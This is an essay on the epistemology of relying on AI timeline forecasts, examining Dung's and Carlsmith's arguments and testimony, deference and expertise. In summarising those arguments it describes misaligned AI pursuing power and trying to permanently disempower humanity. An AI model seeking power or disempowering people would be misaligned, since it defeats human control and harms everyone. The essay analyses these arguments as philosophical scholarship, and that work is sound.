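# Whether philosophers can responsibly defer to outside forecasts about when advanced AI arrives

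## What does a philosopher rely on when an argument gives a date for advanced AI?

Advanced AI is artificial intelligence at or above human level across most cognitive work. Philosophers who argue that it could bring catastrophe often need an arrival premise, a claim that such AI will or may exist by a certain date. They usually support this premise with a timeline forecast, which gives either a date for a defined AI milestone or the probability of reaching it by a given date. AI researchers give such forecasts in surveys, volunteers give them on forecasting websites, and analysts derive them from models of computing power. Most philosophers cannot check these forecasts. Whether they may still rely on them is a question in epistemology, the study of knowledge and justified belief, and draws on its work on testimony, expertise and disagreement.

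In philosophy, testimony is what someone tells us, taken as a reason to believe it. A passenger relies on testimony when she believes that the train leaves at nine because the clerk told her. Deference means adopting a view, or moving towards it, because a better-placed person holds it, without assessing that person's reasons. Beliefs about the future usually come in degrees, and a credence is a degree of belief expressed as a probability between 0 and 1. Forecasters often summarise their credences about possible arrival dates with a median year, the year by which they think arrival is as likely as not. A median year of 2050 leaves a one-in-two chance that the event comes later or never, so it is not a prediction that the event will happen in 2050.

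### Dung's argument for disempowerment by 2100

Dung (2025), in *The argument for near-term human disempowerment through AI*, defends the conclusion that AI will permanently disempower humanity by 2100. Permanent disempowerment covers any lasting condition in which humanity cannot determine its own future, and Dung thinks extinction its most likely form. He wrote the paper partly because most arguments of this type lived in blog posts and think-tank reports, which gave critics no clear target. His version has five premises:

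1. By 2100, humanity is capable of building AI that could permanently disempower it.
2. If humanity is capable of building such AI by 2100, someone will build it by then.
3. If someone builds such AI, some of it will be misaligned, which means that it will pursue goals other than those its designers want.
4. If misaligned AI with this capability exists, some of it will try to disempower humanity.
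5. If such AI tries, it will succeed by 2100.

Only the first premise asserts a date unconditionally. The other four are conditionals that extend the 2100 date to the conclusion. Dung uses "capable of disempowering humanity" to mean that an AI would succeed if it tried. This makes the fifth premise close to a tautology, except that an AI built in 2099 might not succeed until 2101. The argument therefore depends more on the first premise. Dung thinks superiority to people in some domains that confer power, such as military strategy, hacking or persuasion, could be enough. He chose 2100 on pragmatic grounds, since a later year would make the argument easier to accept and an earlier one would make the conclusion more radical.

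Dung's case for the first premise starts with the record of scaling, which means training language models with more parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), more data, and more compute (the amount of calculation used in training). A model's error in predicting text falls along a power law as these inputs grow, so each tenfold increase in one of them cuts the error by a roughly constant proportion, as long as the other two do not limit the improvement. Dung adds that larger models gained abilities that smaller ones lacked, and that nobody has identified an important capacity that doesn't improve with scale. The distance from GPT-1 to GPT-4, the leading model when he wrote, also seemed to him much greater than the distance from GPT-4 to human-level reasoning. He thinks the best-supported hypothesis is that further scaling, perhaps with moderate adjustments, will lead to artificial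 general intelligence (AGI), by which he means AI superior to humans in all or virtually all cognitive capacities.

Scaling needs compute, and Dung relies on Cotra (2020) for this part of the argument. *Draft report on AI timelines* presents a forecasting model, known as biological anchors, that Cotra built for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy. The model projects how much compute developers will be able to buy for a training run, given falling prices and rising budgets. It also estimates how much they would need, based on the computing power of a human brain, the computation in a human lifetime, or the computation in the whole course of natural selection. The forecast date is when developers can buy as much compute as they would need.

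Dung uses only the half of Cotra's forecast that concerns the supply of compute. He reports her estimate that the compute available for the largest training runs will grow by roughly ten orders of magnitude (a factor of ten billion) between 2025 and 2100. From this he infers that if scaling suffices for AGI, developers can reach the necessary scale before the century ends. This inference has a gap, because scaling might suffice in principle but require twelve orders of magnitude. The other half of Cotra's forecast addresses how much compute AGI would require, but Dung relies instead on his judgement that the best models are already fairly close to human-level reasoning.

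Dung concedes that predicting technology in advance is very hard and often impossible. He thinks this counts equally against certainty that powerful AI will arrive by 2100 and extreme confidence that it will not. The field of AI dates from 1956, so more years remain until 2100 than the field has existed, and another breakthrough could come if scaling fails. He says readers who expect a nuclear war or similar shock to halt technological progress should lower their confidence in the premise. He concludes that there is a "significant probability" that the premise is true, though the premise itself is stated without a probability. He encourages readers to treat the argument probabilistically and form their own estimates, but the paper does not give the number they would need to do so.

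### A footnote and a percentage

Bales, D'Alessandro and Kirk-Giannini (2024), in *Artificial Intelligence*, review two arguments for catastrophic risk from AI and rely much less on a specific date. They write in their introduction that we may "soon" share the world with a new kind of highly capable thinking thing. In a footnote to "soon", they cite a 2023 survey of AI researchers that put a 50% chance on superhuman general-purpose AI by 2047, and the forecasting website Metaculus, where more than 2,500 predictions combined to give 2032 for human-level AI. These were the figures available to them in January 2024. They add that long-term technological prediction is hard even for experts, and that the history of AI timelines suggests AI may be especially hard to predict. They advise readers to treat the arguments as attempts to show that catastrophic risk is plausible, which is well short of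 proving it.

Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, assigns a 65% probability to the first premise of his argument, that by 2070 it will become possible and financially feasible to build "APS" systems. These systems have advanced capability (they outperform the best humans at some tasks that confer power), agentic planning (they make and execute plans in pursuit of objectives) and strategic awareness (they understand what gaining power would bring about). He picked 2070 so that he and many of his readers could expect to live to see the claim tested, and he notes that the main arguments do not depend on any particular period.

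Carlsmith lists three data points from April 2021. In Cotra's model, the probability of "transformative" AI by 2070 was more than 65%. Forecasters on Metaculus gave a median date of 2038 for the first publicly known AGI, and a median probability of 54% for parity between human and machine intelligence by 2040. Experts surveyed for a 2017 paper put the chance that machines would beat human workers at every task by 2066 at more than 30% or more than 50%, depending on how the question was asked. He thinks the experts' specific numbers deserve little weight, because their answers were inconsistent. His own figure of 65% comes mainly from his subjective forecast, which draws on investigations at Open Philanthropy, where he worked, and on expert and personal opinion. He could imagine going somewhat lower, though he would find anything under 10% "weirdly confident", and he invites readers to substitute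 their own figure.

Philosophers who criticize the argument often do not contest its premise about timing. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, notes that a critic could question whether such systems will be feasible by 2070, but he objects instead to the claim that AI systems would seek power to a catastrophic degree.

### Adopting a date, borrowing a model, citing opinion

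These writers lean on forecasters in different ways, and the way matters most when the forecasters turn out to be wrong.

A philosopher adopts a forecaster's date when the arrival premise repeats it. For example, the researchers in a survey put a 50% chance on arrival by 2047, so the argument assigns a credence of 0.5 to arrival by then. This is full deference, because the philosopher's only ground for the premise is that those people hold it. If their opinion carries no information, nothing supports the premise. None of the three works does this outright, though Carlsmith comes closest. Dung remarks that Carlsmith supports his first premise with second-order evidence such as surveys, which is evidence about what informed people think rather than about AI itself. That describes the three data points well but the 65% less well, since Carlsmith presents the number as his own judgement and a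 reader cannot tell how much of it is deference. He does warn that the people he talks to most about these issues are friends and colleagues, a group heavily selected for being worried about the same issues.

Dung borrows Cotra's compute projections and fits one of her results into an argument of his own. He still takes the ten orders of magnitude on her word, and Cotra warned when she released the draft that it might well contain errors. But a reader can see which number matters and ask what happens if it is six. Dung also uses the model cautiously. Karnofsky, in *“Biological anchors” is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines*, recommends Cotra's method as a way to set limits on the date, and "by 2100" is a loose limit. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of the field, criticises the model as fragile because it rests on order-of-magnitude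 estimates of biological computation and modest changes to its parameters can move the date by decades. Dung leaves out the half of the model that contains the biological estimates. His premise about 2100 might also survive an error of two or three decades, which would ruin a premise about 2047.

Cotra's forecast shows why it matters whether a philosopher relies on a model's premises or on its date. In *Two year update on my personal AI timelines*, Cotra recalls that her model gave about a 15% chance of transformative AI by 2036 and a median of about 2050. The blogger Scott Alexander reviewed the model in 2026 in Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* and judged its premises impressively correct but its conclusion twenty years too late. If he is right, a philosopher who adopted the date would have repeated the error, while one who used only the premises might have avoided it.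 This is a single case, and a model with wrong premises can also produce an accurate date by luck.

Bales and colleagues cite forecasts only to show that informed people take a date seriously. The fifteen years between 2032 and 2047 hardly matter for this purpose, since either date would justify the word "soon". The forecasters still have to know something about the subject, because a thousand uninformed guesses would not make a date plausible. A later writer who wants to put a probability on the premise that advanced AI will arrive soon cannot get it from the fact that serious people consider 2047 possible.

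### Different milestones under similar names

Small differences in how a forecast describes advanced AI can move the date a long way. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports the survey behind the 2047 figure, which had 2,778 respondents. The researchers asked most respondents about "high-level machine intelligence", which exists when unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Respondents were to assume that science continues without major disruption and to consider whether the machines were feasible, ignoring whether anyone would adopt them. The researchers fitted a probability curve to each person's answers and averaged the curves. The average reached 50% in 2047.

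A smaller group answered a question about "full automation of labor", which exists when machines could carry out every occupation better and more cheaply than people. Their average forecast reached 50% in 2116. The answers to the two questions are 69 years apart, although the milestones look nearly equivalent, since occupations consist of tasks. Grace and colleagues do not know why. The wording may be responsible, but the questions also differed in other ways. Only the first carried the no-disruption assumption, and the second came after questions about particular jobs, such as surgeon and truck driver, which may have changed how people thought about the matter. The gap also appeared in *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), the earlier survey that Carlsmith drew on, where respondents put the 50% mark for full automation 122 years away. If Bales and colleagues had quoted 2116 in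 their footnote, they would have had to defend the word "soon".

The labels are also ambiguous. The abbreviation HLMI can stand for "high-level machine intelligence", as above, or "human-level machine intelligence". *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022), which reports a 2019 survey, defines the human-level version as machines outdoing the median paid worker at more than 90% of economically relevant tasks, which is less demanding than outdoing workers at every task. "AGI" is even less precise. Carlsmith observes that some writers use it for a human-like ability to learn, and others for little more than "the big AI thing". Some recent forecasts include an "automated coder" milestone, meaning a system that could take over the programming work of a company developing AI.

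The table sets out the milestones behind the main figures, each as cited or estimated at the time.

| Milestone | What it requires | Figure |
|---|---|---|
| High-level machine intelligence | Machines do every task better and more cheaply than workers | 50% by 2047 (Grace and colleagues, survey of 2023) |
| Full automation of labor | Machines could do every occupation better and more cheaply | 50% by 2116 (same survey) |
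| AGI, on Metaculus | Conditions set by the website's question | 2032, as of January 2024 (Bales and colleagues) |
| Transformative AI | A transition on the scale of the industrial revolution | Median about 2050, in 2020 (Cotra) |
| APS systems | Superhuman skill at some power-conferring tasks, with planning and strategic awareness | 65% by 2070, in 2021 (Carlsmith) |
| AI capable of disempowering humanity | Success if it tried | By 2100, with no probability (Dung) |

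A forecast of one milestone supports a premise about another without further argument only if reaching the first guarantees reaching the second. Machines that can do every task can also write software, so a forecast of high-level machine intelligence by 2047 implies an automated coder by 2047. But an automated coder might be no use at military strategy or persuasion. A philosopher who cites a forecast of one in support of Dung's first premise therefore has to add a claim linking the two, for example that automated programming would quickly produce AI that is good at everything else. That claim may be true, but it needs its own argument.

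Carlsmith's data points also require a further inference, since none of them concerns APS systems. He chose a capability threshold below "human-level AI" and "AGI", so in that respect forecasts of those more demanding milestones should, if anything, be too late for his purpose. But APS systems must also have planning and strategic awareness, and Carlsmith allows that collections of specialised systems without these properties might end up doing most of the work.

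Whether an old forecast still looks plausible also depends on which milestone it was for. Alexander treats Cotra's median as a date for AGI, and he writes in the podcast version of his essay (Astral Codex Ten Podcast, 2026) that a timeline centred on the 2050s "no longer seems plausible". But Cotra was forecasting AI powerful enough to raise world economic growth from 2 or 3% a year to 20 or 30%. Someone could consistently expect AGI within a few years and still think 2050 a reasonable median for AI that powerful.

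## When is it reasonable to believe experts whose reasons you cannot check?

Dung took the projected growth in compute on Cotra's word, and most of his readers will rely on him for it. People form many of their beliefs this way. Hardwig begins *Epistemic Dependence* (1985) with examples of his own. He believes that smoking causes lung cancer, that his car stalls because the carburettor needs rebuilding, and that nuclear power plants are not safe enough, but he doesn't have the evidence for any of these beliefs. He could imagine collecting it for any one of them, but he wouldn't live long enough to do so for all of his beliefs. Philosophers still argue with his account of why such beliefs can be rational.

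### Hardwig's argument

Hardwig considers a person A who has good reasons to believe a proposition p, and a layperson B who does not. A has evidence for p, which Hardwig defines roughly as anything that counts towards establishing that p is true, including sound arguments as well as facts. B's evidence is about A, and gives B reason to think that A has carried out the inquiry that p requires. B therefore has good reasons to believe that A has good reasons to believe p, and Hardwig claims that this gives B a good reason to believe p.

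In simple cases, A need not be an expert. For example, a driver can believe the service station attendant who has just checked her oil. Hardwig thinks expertise comes from sustained and systematic inquiry. When A is an expert, B is in a weaker position than the driver, because B has not done that inquiry and may lack the talent ever to do it. B may also be unable to judge A's evidence, or even to understand it. Hardwig says that after his losing struggle with freshman calculus, he might never be able to obtain the evidence for relativity theory.

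He thinks B's belief can be rational even then, because denying this has absurd consequences. In any complex culture, people collectively know far more that is relevant to a given belief than one person could learn. If beliefs held on trust were irrational, most of anyone's beliefs would be irrational, and people's beliefs would become less rational as their culture's knowledge grew.

Hardwig concludes that rationality sometimes means refusing to think for oneself. A person who insisted on her own judgement about everything would end up with "relatively uninformed, unreliable, crude, untested, and therefore irrational beliefs". A layperson may object to what an expert tells her, but only someone with the expert's training can judge whether the objection is any good, so she may have to accept that it fails even though it still seems good to her. Hardwig does allow her to refuse to defer for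 reasons about the expert himself, such as that he is lying, has a stake in the outcome or is giving in to pressure from his colleagues. Such accusations matter more to laypeople than to the expert's peers, who can test his arguments themselves.

The argument has two limits. A chain of appeals to authority must end with someone who has the necessary evidence. If B relies on C, and C relies on A, who is repeating a rumour, then nobody in the chain has good grounds, however much they trust one another. B must also be able to find out who the experts are, since otherwise B cannot rationally defer to them. Hardwig thinks laypeople are only sometimes unable to do this. A patient who needs a cardiologist can ask other doctors whom they recommend, though this only makes the chain longer. He also thinks a layperson who picks a lesser expert by mistake will still do better than she would alone. Where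 even the best experts disagree, he advises her to suspend belief or to admit that she has no rational basis for choosing.

In a footnote to the paper, Hardwig says that experts are less likely to be mistaken than other people whenever sustained inquiry is both necessary for answering a question and effective in answering it. Someone who has spent thirty years looking for patterns in the spins of a fair roulette wheel can't predict the next spin any better than a newcomer can. This condition matters for AI forecasts because people may have studied AI for years without getting better at predicting when advanced AI will arrive.

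### Is an expert's word evidence?

Hardwig thought that a layperson's good reason for believing an expert's claim is not evidence for the claim. He argued that when the layperson discovers that the expert has data, the case for the claim is no stronger than before, because the expert already had the data. Later writers mostly reject this. Worsnip, in *Deference to Experts*, thinks it depends on an unnecessarily narrow notion of evidence, since a reliable person's saying something is itself evidence for it. Almassi (2007), in *Experts, Evidence, and Epistemic Independence*, argues that Hardwig's view also fits badly with his own observation that experts depend on one another. If an expert learned something from a colleague, then by Hardwig's account she has no evidence for it, and a layperson who supposes that she does is mistaken.

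Moretti, in *Evidence of expert's evidence is evidence*, supports the objection with a proof in probability theory. He counts one fact as evidence for another if learning the first should raise one's credence in the second. An expert's assertion of p makes it more likely that she has strong evidence for p, and her having strong evidence makes p more likely. These two facts alone don't guarantee that the assertion makes p more likely. For example, learning that an animal is a penguin makes it certain that it is a bird, and birds are more likely than other animals to fly, but penguins don't fly. Moretti therefore adds the condition that, once the listener knows whether the expert has strong evidence for p, hearing her assert p must not lower the listener's credence in p. If this condition holds, the assertion is evidence for p.

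Using invented numbers, suppose B thinks there is a 0.2 chance that the expert has strong evidence for p, and that hearing her assert p raises this to 0.9. Suppose also that B's credence in p would be 0.9 if B were sure the expert had this evidence and 0.4 if B were sure she did not, and that the assertion makes no other difference. Hearing it then raises B's credence in p from 0.50 (0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.4) to 0.85 (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.4). But if the best evidence anyone could have would bring B's credence only to 0.5, the same assertion raises it from 0.42 to 0.49. B trusts the expert equally in both cases, but the assertion has less effect in the second because the evidence behind it is weaker.

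Moretti limits his proof to mathematics and natural science, because a prediction about society can help to cause or prevent what it predicts. If a leading economist announces that share prices are about to fall, the announcement may start the fall. Forecasts of advanced AI could have similar effects. A widely believed early date might attract investment that brings the date forward, or provoke regulation that delays it, regardless of what the forecaster knew.

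Moretti concedes that Hardwig might be right about a whole community's evidence, since the community has no more data after B hears of A's data than before. This matters when philosophers count the support for a premise about when advanced AI will arrive. If one writer cites a survey and ten others cite that writer, there is still only one survey. Hardwig also said that B's reasons, whatever we call them, depend on A's, and this seems right. If the survey respondents were guessing, further citations will not make their answers more reliable.

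### Does trust need evidence of reliability?

Hardwig expects B to have good reasons for relying on A, but some philosophers think a listener needs less. In *Sincerity and the Reliability of Testimony*, Graham (2016) describes a stranger who says she grew up in Spokane. Her listener has no evidence either way about whether she is trustworthy. Reductionists, who follow David Hume, think the justification for believing testimony reduces to other kinds of evidence, so he should suspend belief until he has grounds for thinking her sincere and competent. Non-reductionists, who follow Thomas Reid, say he may believe her without such grounds.

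Tyler Burge sided with Reid in a 1993 paper, "Content Preservation". Under his Acceptance Principle, a person is entitled to accept whatever someone presents as true if she understands it and has no stronger reasons not to. Burge argued that an intelligible assertion indicates a rational source, and that a rational source is normally a guide to the truth. An occasional lie does not remove the entitlement, just as an occasional illusion does not stop people from relying on their eyes. Graham accepts the principle but doubts that reason alone can establish it, because whether people usually tell the truth may depend on contingent facts about social life.

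C. A. J. Coady attacked reductionism more directly in his book *Testimony* (1992). Hume had said that we trust reports because experience shows that they usually match the facts, and Coady asked whose experience Hume meant. No individual has checked more than a tiny share of the reports she accepts. If Hume meant people's collective experience, an individual knows about that only from testimony, which is what Hume was trying to justify trusting.

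Reductionists worry that default trust makes people gullible. *The Ad Verecundiam Fallacy And Appeals To Expert Testimony* (2006) raises the related objection that Burge's view cannot adequately distinguish legitimate appeals to authority from fallacious ones. An actor's opinion on vaccines is as intelligible as an immunologist's. Burge could answer that most listeners have reasons to doubt the actor, but then they rely heavily on background knowledge to tell the two apart.

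Reductionists and non-reductionists nearly agree about timeline forecasts. A non-reductionist reading Grace and colleagues can accept by default that the averaged answers to their survey reached 50% in 2047, since this is an ordinary report of what people wrote down. But Burge's principle allows for contrary reasons, and she has some against adopting 2047 as her own median year. Milestones that sound much the same received 2116 in that survey and 2032 on Metaculus. Knowing this, she can't take any of the dates at face value. She needs positive evidence that the forecasters are reliable, which reductionists require from the start.

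### Replacing your own reasons or adding to them

Someone with good reason to trust an expert may also have his own reasons that bear on the question, and philosophers disagree about what he should do with them. Preemption is the view that an authority's opinion replaces one's own reasons instead of being weighed with them. Joseph Raz developed it for political authority, and Linda Zagzebski applied it to belief in her 2012 book *Epistemic Authority*. For example, a driver who accepts the law's authority stops at a red light even when she is in a hurry, without weighing her hurry against the law. According to a review of the book in *Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews*, the reason to believe an authority does not depend on what the authority believes. A philosopher who defers in this way to a survey's estimate that advanced AI will arrive in 2047 must therefore have been ready to write 2080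 if that had been the estimate.

The best argument for preemption comes from Raz. Lackey (2018) calls it the Track Record Argument in *Experts and Peer Disagreement*. Suppose I know that A makes fewer mistakes than I do on some range of questions. I might form my own opinion on each question and then give extra weight to A's. When the extra weight leads me to adopt A's answer, I do as well as A, but when I still favor my own, I keep my higher rate of error, so I reach A's level only if I defer every time.

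For example, suppose that A answers 80% of yes-or-no questions correctly and I answer 60% correctly, and that our mistakes are independent. We will disagree on 44% of the questions. I will be right and A wrong on 12% of all questions, so when we disagree I am right only about 27% of the time. Zagzebski also cites experiments in which a green light flashes 75% of the time and a red light flashes the rest of the time. People tend to guess green 75% of the time, so they are right 62.5% of the time. Rats always choose green, so they are right 75% of the time.

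Critics question Raz's assumption that no other relevant information is available. I may be able to tell which of my answers are likely to be right. A person who is right 60% of the time overall may hardly ever be wrong about simple sums. Lackey imagines a pastor, whom his congregation trusts on moral questions, announcing that women are morally inferior to men. If his word replaces all their other reasons, they have no reason left to reject the claim. She also objects to one of Zagzebski's tests for an authority, which is whether I judge that beliefs I take from the authority will survive my own conscientious reflection better than those I work out alone. A cult could easily pass this test with its members, because it has shaped how they reflect. Lackey prefers to treat experts as advisers, whose opinions are part of the listener's total evidence, though often a weighty part.

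In *Preemptive Authority*, Grundmann defends a narrower version of preemption. If you see red objects and then learn that a red lamp is shining on them, they still look red, but you can no longer use their appearance as evidence of their colour. He thinks an expert's opinion affects a layperson's own evidence in the same way. In *Epistemic Authority*, Constantin and Grundmann explain that the layperson has reason to think the expert's belief came from a better evaluation of the same evidence. Only reasons from within the expert's field lose their force, so a layperson may still reject a claim because it contradicts itself or because other experts deny it. Grundmann accepts that she will sometimes have to believe things that strike her as absurd, since some of them are true. For example, if you added 12 metres to a rope tied tightly around the equator, it would stand about 1.9 metres off the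 ground, though most people guess close to zero.

The total-evidence view has a practical weakness because people weigh evidence badly and overrate their own judgement. Worsnip suggests that an ideal reasoner might give her own assessment a little weight beside the expert's, but that ordinary people may do better to give theirs none. The case for giving it none is strongest when they are not competent to assess the evidence at all, as when someone without training tries to interpret raw climate data. Worsnip also thinks that Lackey's objection is weaker when nearly all the experts agree, since it is hard to imagine most genuine experts endorsing something absurd. The choice between the views therefore matters most when a partly competent person is weighing the opinion of only one expert or a few.

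Many philosophers who read timeline forecasts are in this position, and it is doubtful that the forecasts meet the conditions for preemption. Hicks (2023), in *Epistemic interdependence or epistemic hierarchy*, points out that Grundmann expects an authority to have considered all of the layperson's relevant evidence. Hicks gives the counterexample of ACT-UP, a group of AIDS activists who challenged the public health authorities and acquired expertise without formal training. Old forecasts also fail this condition. Grace and colleagues surveyed researchers in 2023, so a philosopher writing in 2026 has seen three years of evidence that the respondents could not have considered, and their answers give her no reason to ignore it.

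Even a defender of preemption could let Carlsmith discount the surveyed experts for their inconsistent answers, since noticing an inconsistency requires no knowledge of AI. His own figure of 65% is harder to reconcile with preemption, unless he counts as an expert.

### How specialists divide the work

Researchers depend on one another much as laypeople depend on researchers. Hardwig describes a particle physics experiment whose report had 99 authors. The team spent about 50 person-years on the equipment and perhaps another 50 on collecting data. They then examined more than two million pictures to find 47 events of the kind they wanted. Nobody could have done this alone, and many of the authors would not have known how the team had arrived at a given number in the report. Hardwig concludes that either a person can know something without having the evidence for it, or the group knows it and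 no single member does.

Kappel's *Believing on Trust* (2014) describes the structure of such projects more exactly. Each specialist knows one premise first-hand, and another member understands how the premises together support the conclusion. Nobody has enough evidence to establish that the others have done their parts properly. Kappel thinks the members can still know the conclusion if they are disposed to trust the right sources and to stop trusting them when they learn that something is wrong. He credits Sanford Goldberg, who argued in *Relying on Others* (2010) that the reliability of a belief based on testimony depends partly on how the speaker formed it. A listener can therefore end up with a badly formed belief through no fault of her own.

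In a 1990 paper on the division of labour in science, Philip Kitcher argued that a scientific community can do better if its members spread themselves over rival approaches, including some that most of them think less promising. This helps outsiders only if the specialists then compare results and correct one another, and if outsiders can count on hearing about the corrections. William Bugg, one of the physicists in Hardwig's example, expected another group to produce a considerably better measurement within three years. Dellsén, in *The Epistemic Value of Expert Autonomy*, argues that experts should judge the evidence for themselves, even if laypeople should not. If nine out of ten specialists have deferred to the tenth, an outsider who hears the same opinion from all ten learns little more than she would from one.

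Cotra divides the work in her forecast roughly as Kappel describes. Her estimate of the brain's computing power draws on neuroscience, and her projections of available compute draw on hardware prices and developers' budgets. Specialists can check many of these inputs, and anyone can compare the projected prices with later ones. But the forecast also assumes that transformative AI will arrive once developers can afford the compute she estimates they need. Others have criticised this assumption, but no specialist can test it against earlier cases. If Alexander is right about the model, this assumption probably caused the error in its date.

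The surveys involve even less checking. Each respondent answers the whole question alone, and no colleague reviews the answer. Averaging thousands of answers cancels some individual mistakes but leaves those that the respondents share. In *Value of independence between experts*, Wright (2024) distinguishes two ways experts can be independent, which are thinking for themselves and having different perspectives. AI researchers may answer a survey without consulting anyone and still have learned the same methods and read the same papers.

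### Where the chain ends for a timeline forecast

A philosopher who cites the survey relies on Grace and colleagues, who rely on the respondents. The citation can support a premise about when advanced AI will arrive only if the respondents have the necessary evidence. They have some of it, since they know a good deal about what current systems can do, how quickly these have improved and which research problems remain. But to get from this to a date, they have to judge how a long and unfinished course of research will go.

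It can be reasonable to trust a prediction about something that has not happened yet. A weather forecaster, for example, has measurements of today's atmosphere, and she and her colleagues have checked their methods against the actual weather on thousands of days. Nobody has tested a method for predicting the arrival of advanced AI in this way, because it has never arrived. *What Do Experts Know* asks how laypeople can tell whether an expert's view is expert knowledge or only expert opinion, and considers what disagreement among experts can reveal about this. A researcher who reports how much compute a recent model used may be passing on knowledge, but she is giving an opinion when she says that advanced AI will arrive in 2047.

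One could reply that forecasters usually give probabilities and seldom say outright that AI will arrive by a certain year. The proposition p could then be that the available evidence makes arrival by 2047 about as likely as not, and a chain of testimony for p can end with someone who has collected and weighed that evidence. I think this reply partly succeeds.

Forecasting when advanced AI will arrive requires a judgement about how to weigh evidence. Two forecasters can weigh the same evidence differently, and no observation made before the forecast date will show conclusively which of them weighed it better. Hardwig's usual reason for trusting an expert is that the expert has carried out the necessary inquiry. Both forecasters have done that, so a layperson needs a further reason to think that one of them is good at judgements of this kind.

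Some chains of deference may be circular. Carlsmith drew on Cotra's model, and forecasters on Metaculus can read both. If one forecaster moves their estimate towards a second forecaster's because the second seems well informed, but the second had already moved towards the first, their agreement may be very little evidence about AI. A philosopher who cites both would find this hard to detect, since each forecaster can point to an informed person who holds the same view.

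Even the figure Dung borrowed depends partly on judgement. Records of hardware prices and training budgets can show how quickly compute has grown. But the projection runs to 2100, and for most of that period it ultimately rests on Cotra's opinion about how long the growth can continue.

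## Is anyone an expert on when advanced AI will arrive?

Hardwig's case for deferring to experts assumes that inquiry has made them better than other people at answering the question. The dates of many shorter-range predictions about AI have now passed, so we can check who has forecast its progress well. Whether a good record on those predictions makes anyone an expert on when advanced AI will arrive depends on what expertise requires.

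### What expertise requires

Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, defines an expert as someone who has more true beliefs about her field, or fewer false ones, than the vast majority of people. A high credence in something true also counts in her favour. She must have a substantial body of true beliefs as well, because doing better than most people is not enough if most people know almost nothing. She must also be able to use what she knows to answer new questions correctly.

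Grundmann, in a later paper also called *Experts*, uses Franz Gall, who claimed to read people's personalities from the shapes of their skulls, to illustrate why expertise needs an absolute standard. Gall was never an expert on personality, because nobody can competently judge it that way. Ptolemy was an expert astronomer for his time, although he thought the Sun went round the Earth. If present evidence reveals almost nothing about when advanced AI will arrive, even the best-informed forecaster is no more an expert on that question than Gall was on personality.

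Grundmann also thinks that having true beliefs isn't enough to make someone an expert. He imagines Max, who knows no advanced mathematics but has a friend, a famous mathematician, who answers all his questions correctly. Max has many true mathematical beliefs but isn't a mathematician. Grundmann therefore considers a definition on which an expert has more evidence than most people, reasons from it better, and is competent as a result. By this standard, someone who gets her AI timeline from a forecasting website isn't an expert on the subject, even if the forecast turns out to be right.

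Goldman also distinguishes a field's primary questions, which its researchers most want to answer, from its secondary questions, which concern the existing evidence and what leading researchers make of it. Someone who knows the evidence thoroughly but is wrong about the primary questions is an expert only in a weak sense. Many AI researchers are clearly experts in this weak sense on when advanced AI will arrive, but a philosopher who relies on their predicted dates needs them to be experts in the strong sense, which requires being right about the primary questions.

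The psychologist Daniel Kahneman had spent his career documenting errors of judgement, while his fellow psychologist Gary Klein had studied firefighters and nurses whose quick judgements were often very good. In *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009), they agreed on two conditions for trusting a professional's intuition. Her environment must be regular enough that the cues she can observe reliably indicate what happens next, and she must have had enough practice, with prompt and clear feedback, to learn those connections. Experienced firefighters meet both conditions, but people who pick individual shares or predict political events far ahead mostly do not, however confident they feel.

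AI forecasting meets these conditions only for some questions. Scores on many benchmarks, the standard tests that developers use to compare AI systems, have risen fairly regularly, and a forecaster who predicts next year's scores can check her predictions within a year. The only feedback anyone has had on predictions of when advanced AI will arrive is that some of the predicted dates have passed without it. Kahneman and Klein were writing about intuition, and a forecaster might instead use an explicit model such as Cotra's. But someone still has to choose the model's assumptions, and nobody has had the feedback needed to learn to choose them well.

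### Fields that outsiders cannot check

Even if some forecasters are experts, outsiders need a way to identify them. In *Cognitive Islands and Runaway Echo Chambers* (2018), the philosopher C. Thi Nguyen describes fields in which only an expert can tell who the experts are. Anyone can see whether a mechanic has fixed the car, but a person with no moral or artistic judgement has no comparable way to find a good moral adviser or art critic. Nguyen calls a field a cognitive island if outsiders cannot test competence in it and it has no connection to another field where they can.

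Nguyen thinks outsiders can sometimes find experts on such an island, but he warns that a person with slightly mistaken views will tend to choose advisers who share the mistake. Their advice then makes her judgement worse, and she uses that worse judgement to choose her next advisers. Nguyen calls this a runaway echo chamber. Someone who already suspects that advanced AI is imminent could get into one by reading only the forecasters who seem to her to take the technology seriously. Someone who thinks it is all hype could get into one too.

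Goldman lists track records as the last of five kinds of evidence that a novice can use to choose between experts, and thinks they may be the best. By a novice he means someone who can't use her own opinions in the field to judge the people in it. She can still check some of their past answers, he argues, because a statement can be beyond her reach at one time and within it at another. For example, take the claim that people in Santa Fe, New Mexico, will see a solar eclipse on 22 April 2130. In 2000 only an astronomer could do better than guess whether this was true, but on the day itself anyone standing in a Santa Fe street will know. If someone keeps getting such predictions right, a novice can infer that the predictor has some special way of knowing, without understanding what it is.

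A record of success is unlikely to be luck when there are countless possible answers, as when engineers had to find a series of steps that would land a spacecraft on the Moon. One correct forecast of when advanced AI will arrive could more easily be luck. Thousands of people have offered dates across most of this century, so if advanced AI arrives during it, some of them will have named the right year even if nobody knew when it would arrive.

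Another difference is that people in Santa Fe will agree about whether the eclipse darkened the sky, but they may well disagree about whether a given machine is advanced AI. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* discusses the possibility that AI abilities will stay uneven, with systems programming expertly but failing at simple physical reasoning, so that nobody can say how close a system is to a general human standard. To get a question about AGI that they could settle, the organisers of a 2022 forecasting tournament asked whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom would affirm that AGI existed.

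Astronomers earned trust in their predictions of eclipses in 2130 by predicting earlier eclipses correctly. The closest equivalents to that track record for AI are old predictions of when it would arrive, long-range forecasts on other subjects, and short-range forecasts of AI progress.

### How earlier forecasts turned out

In 1965 Herbert Simon, a founder of AI, wrote that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a man can do. Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala collected 95 predictions of human-level AI for *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To* (2012). More than a third put its arrival about 15 to 25 years after the prediction, regardless of when the prediction was made. The experts' predictions looked no different from those of non-experts, or from predictions that had already failed.

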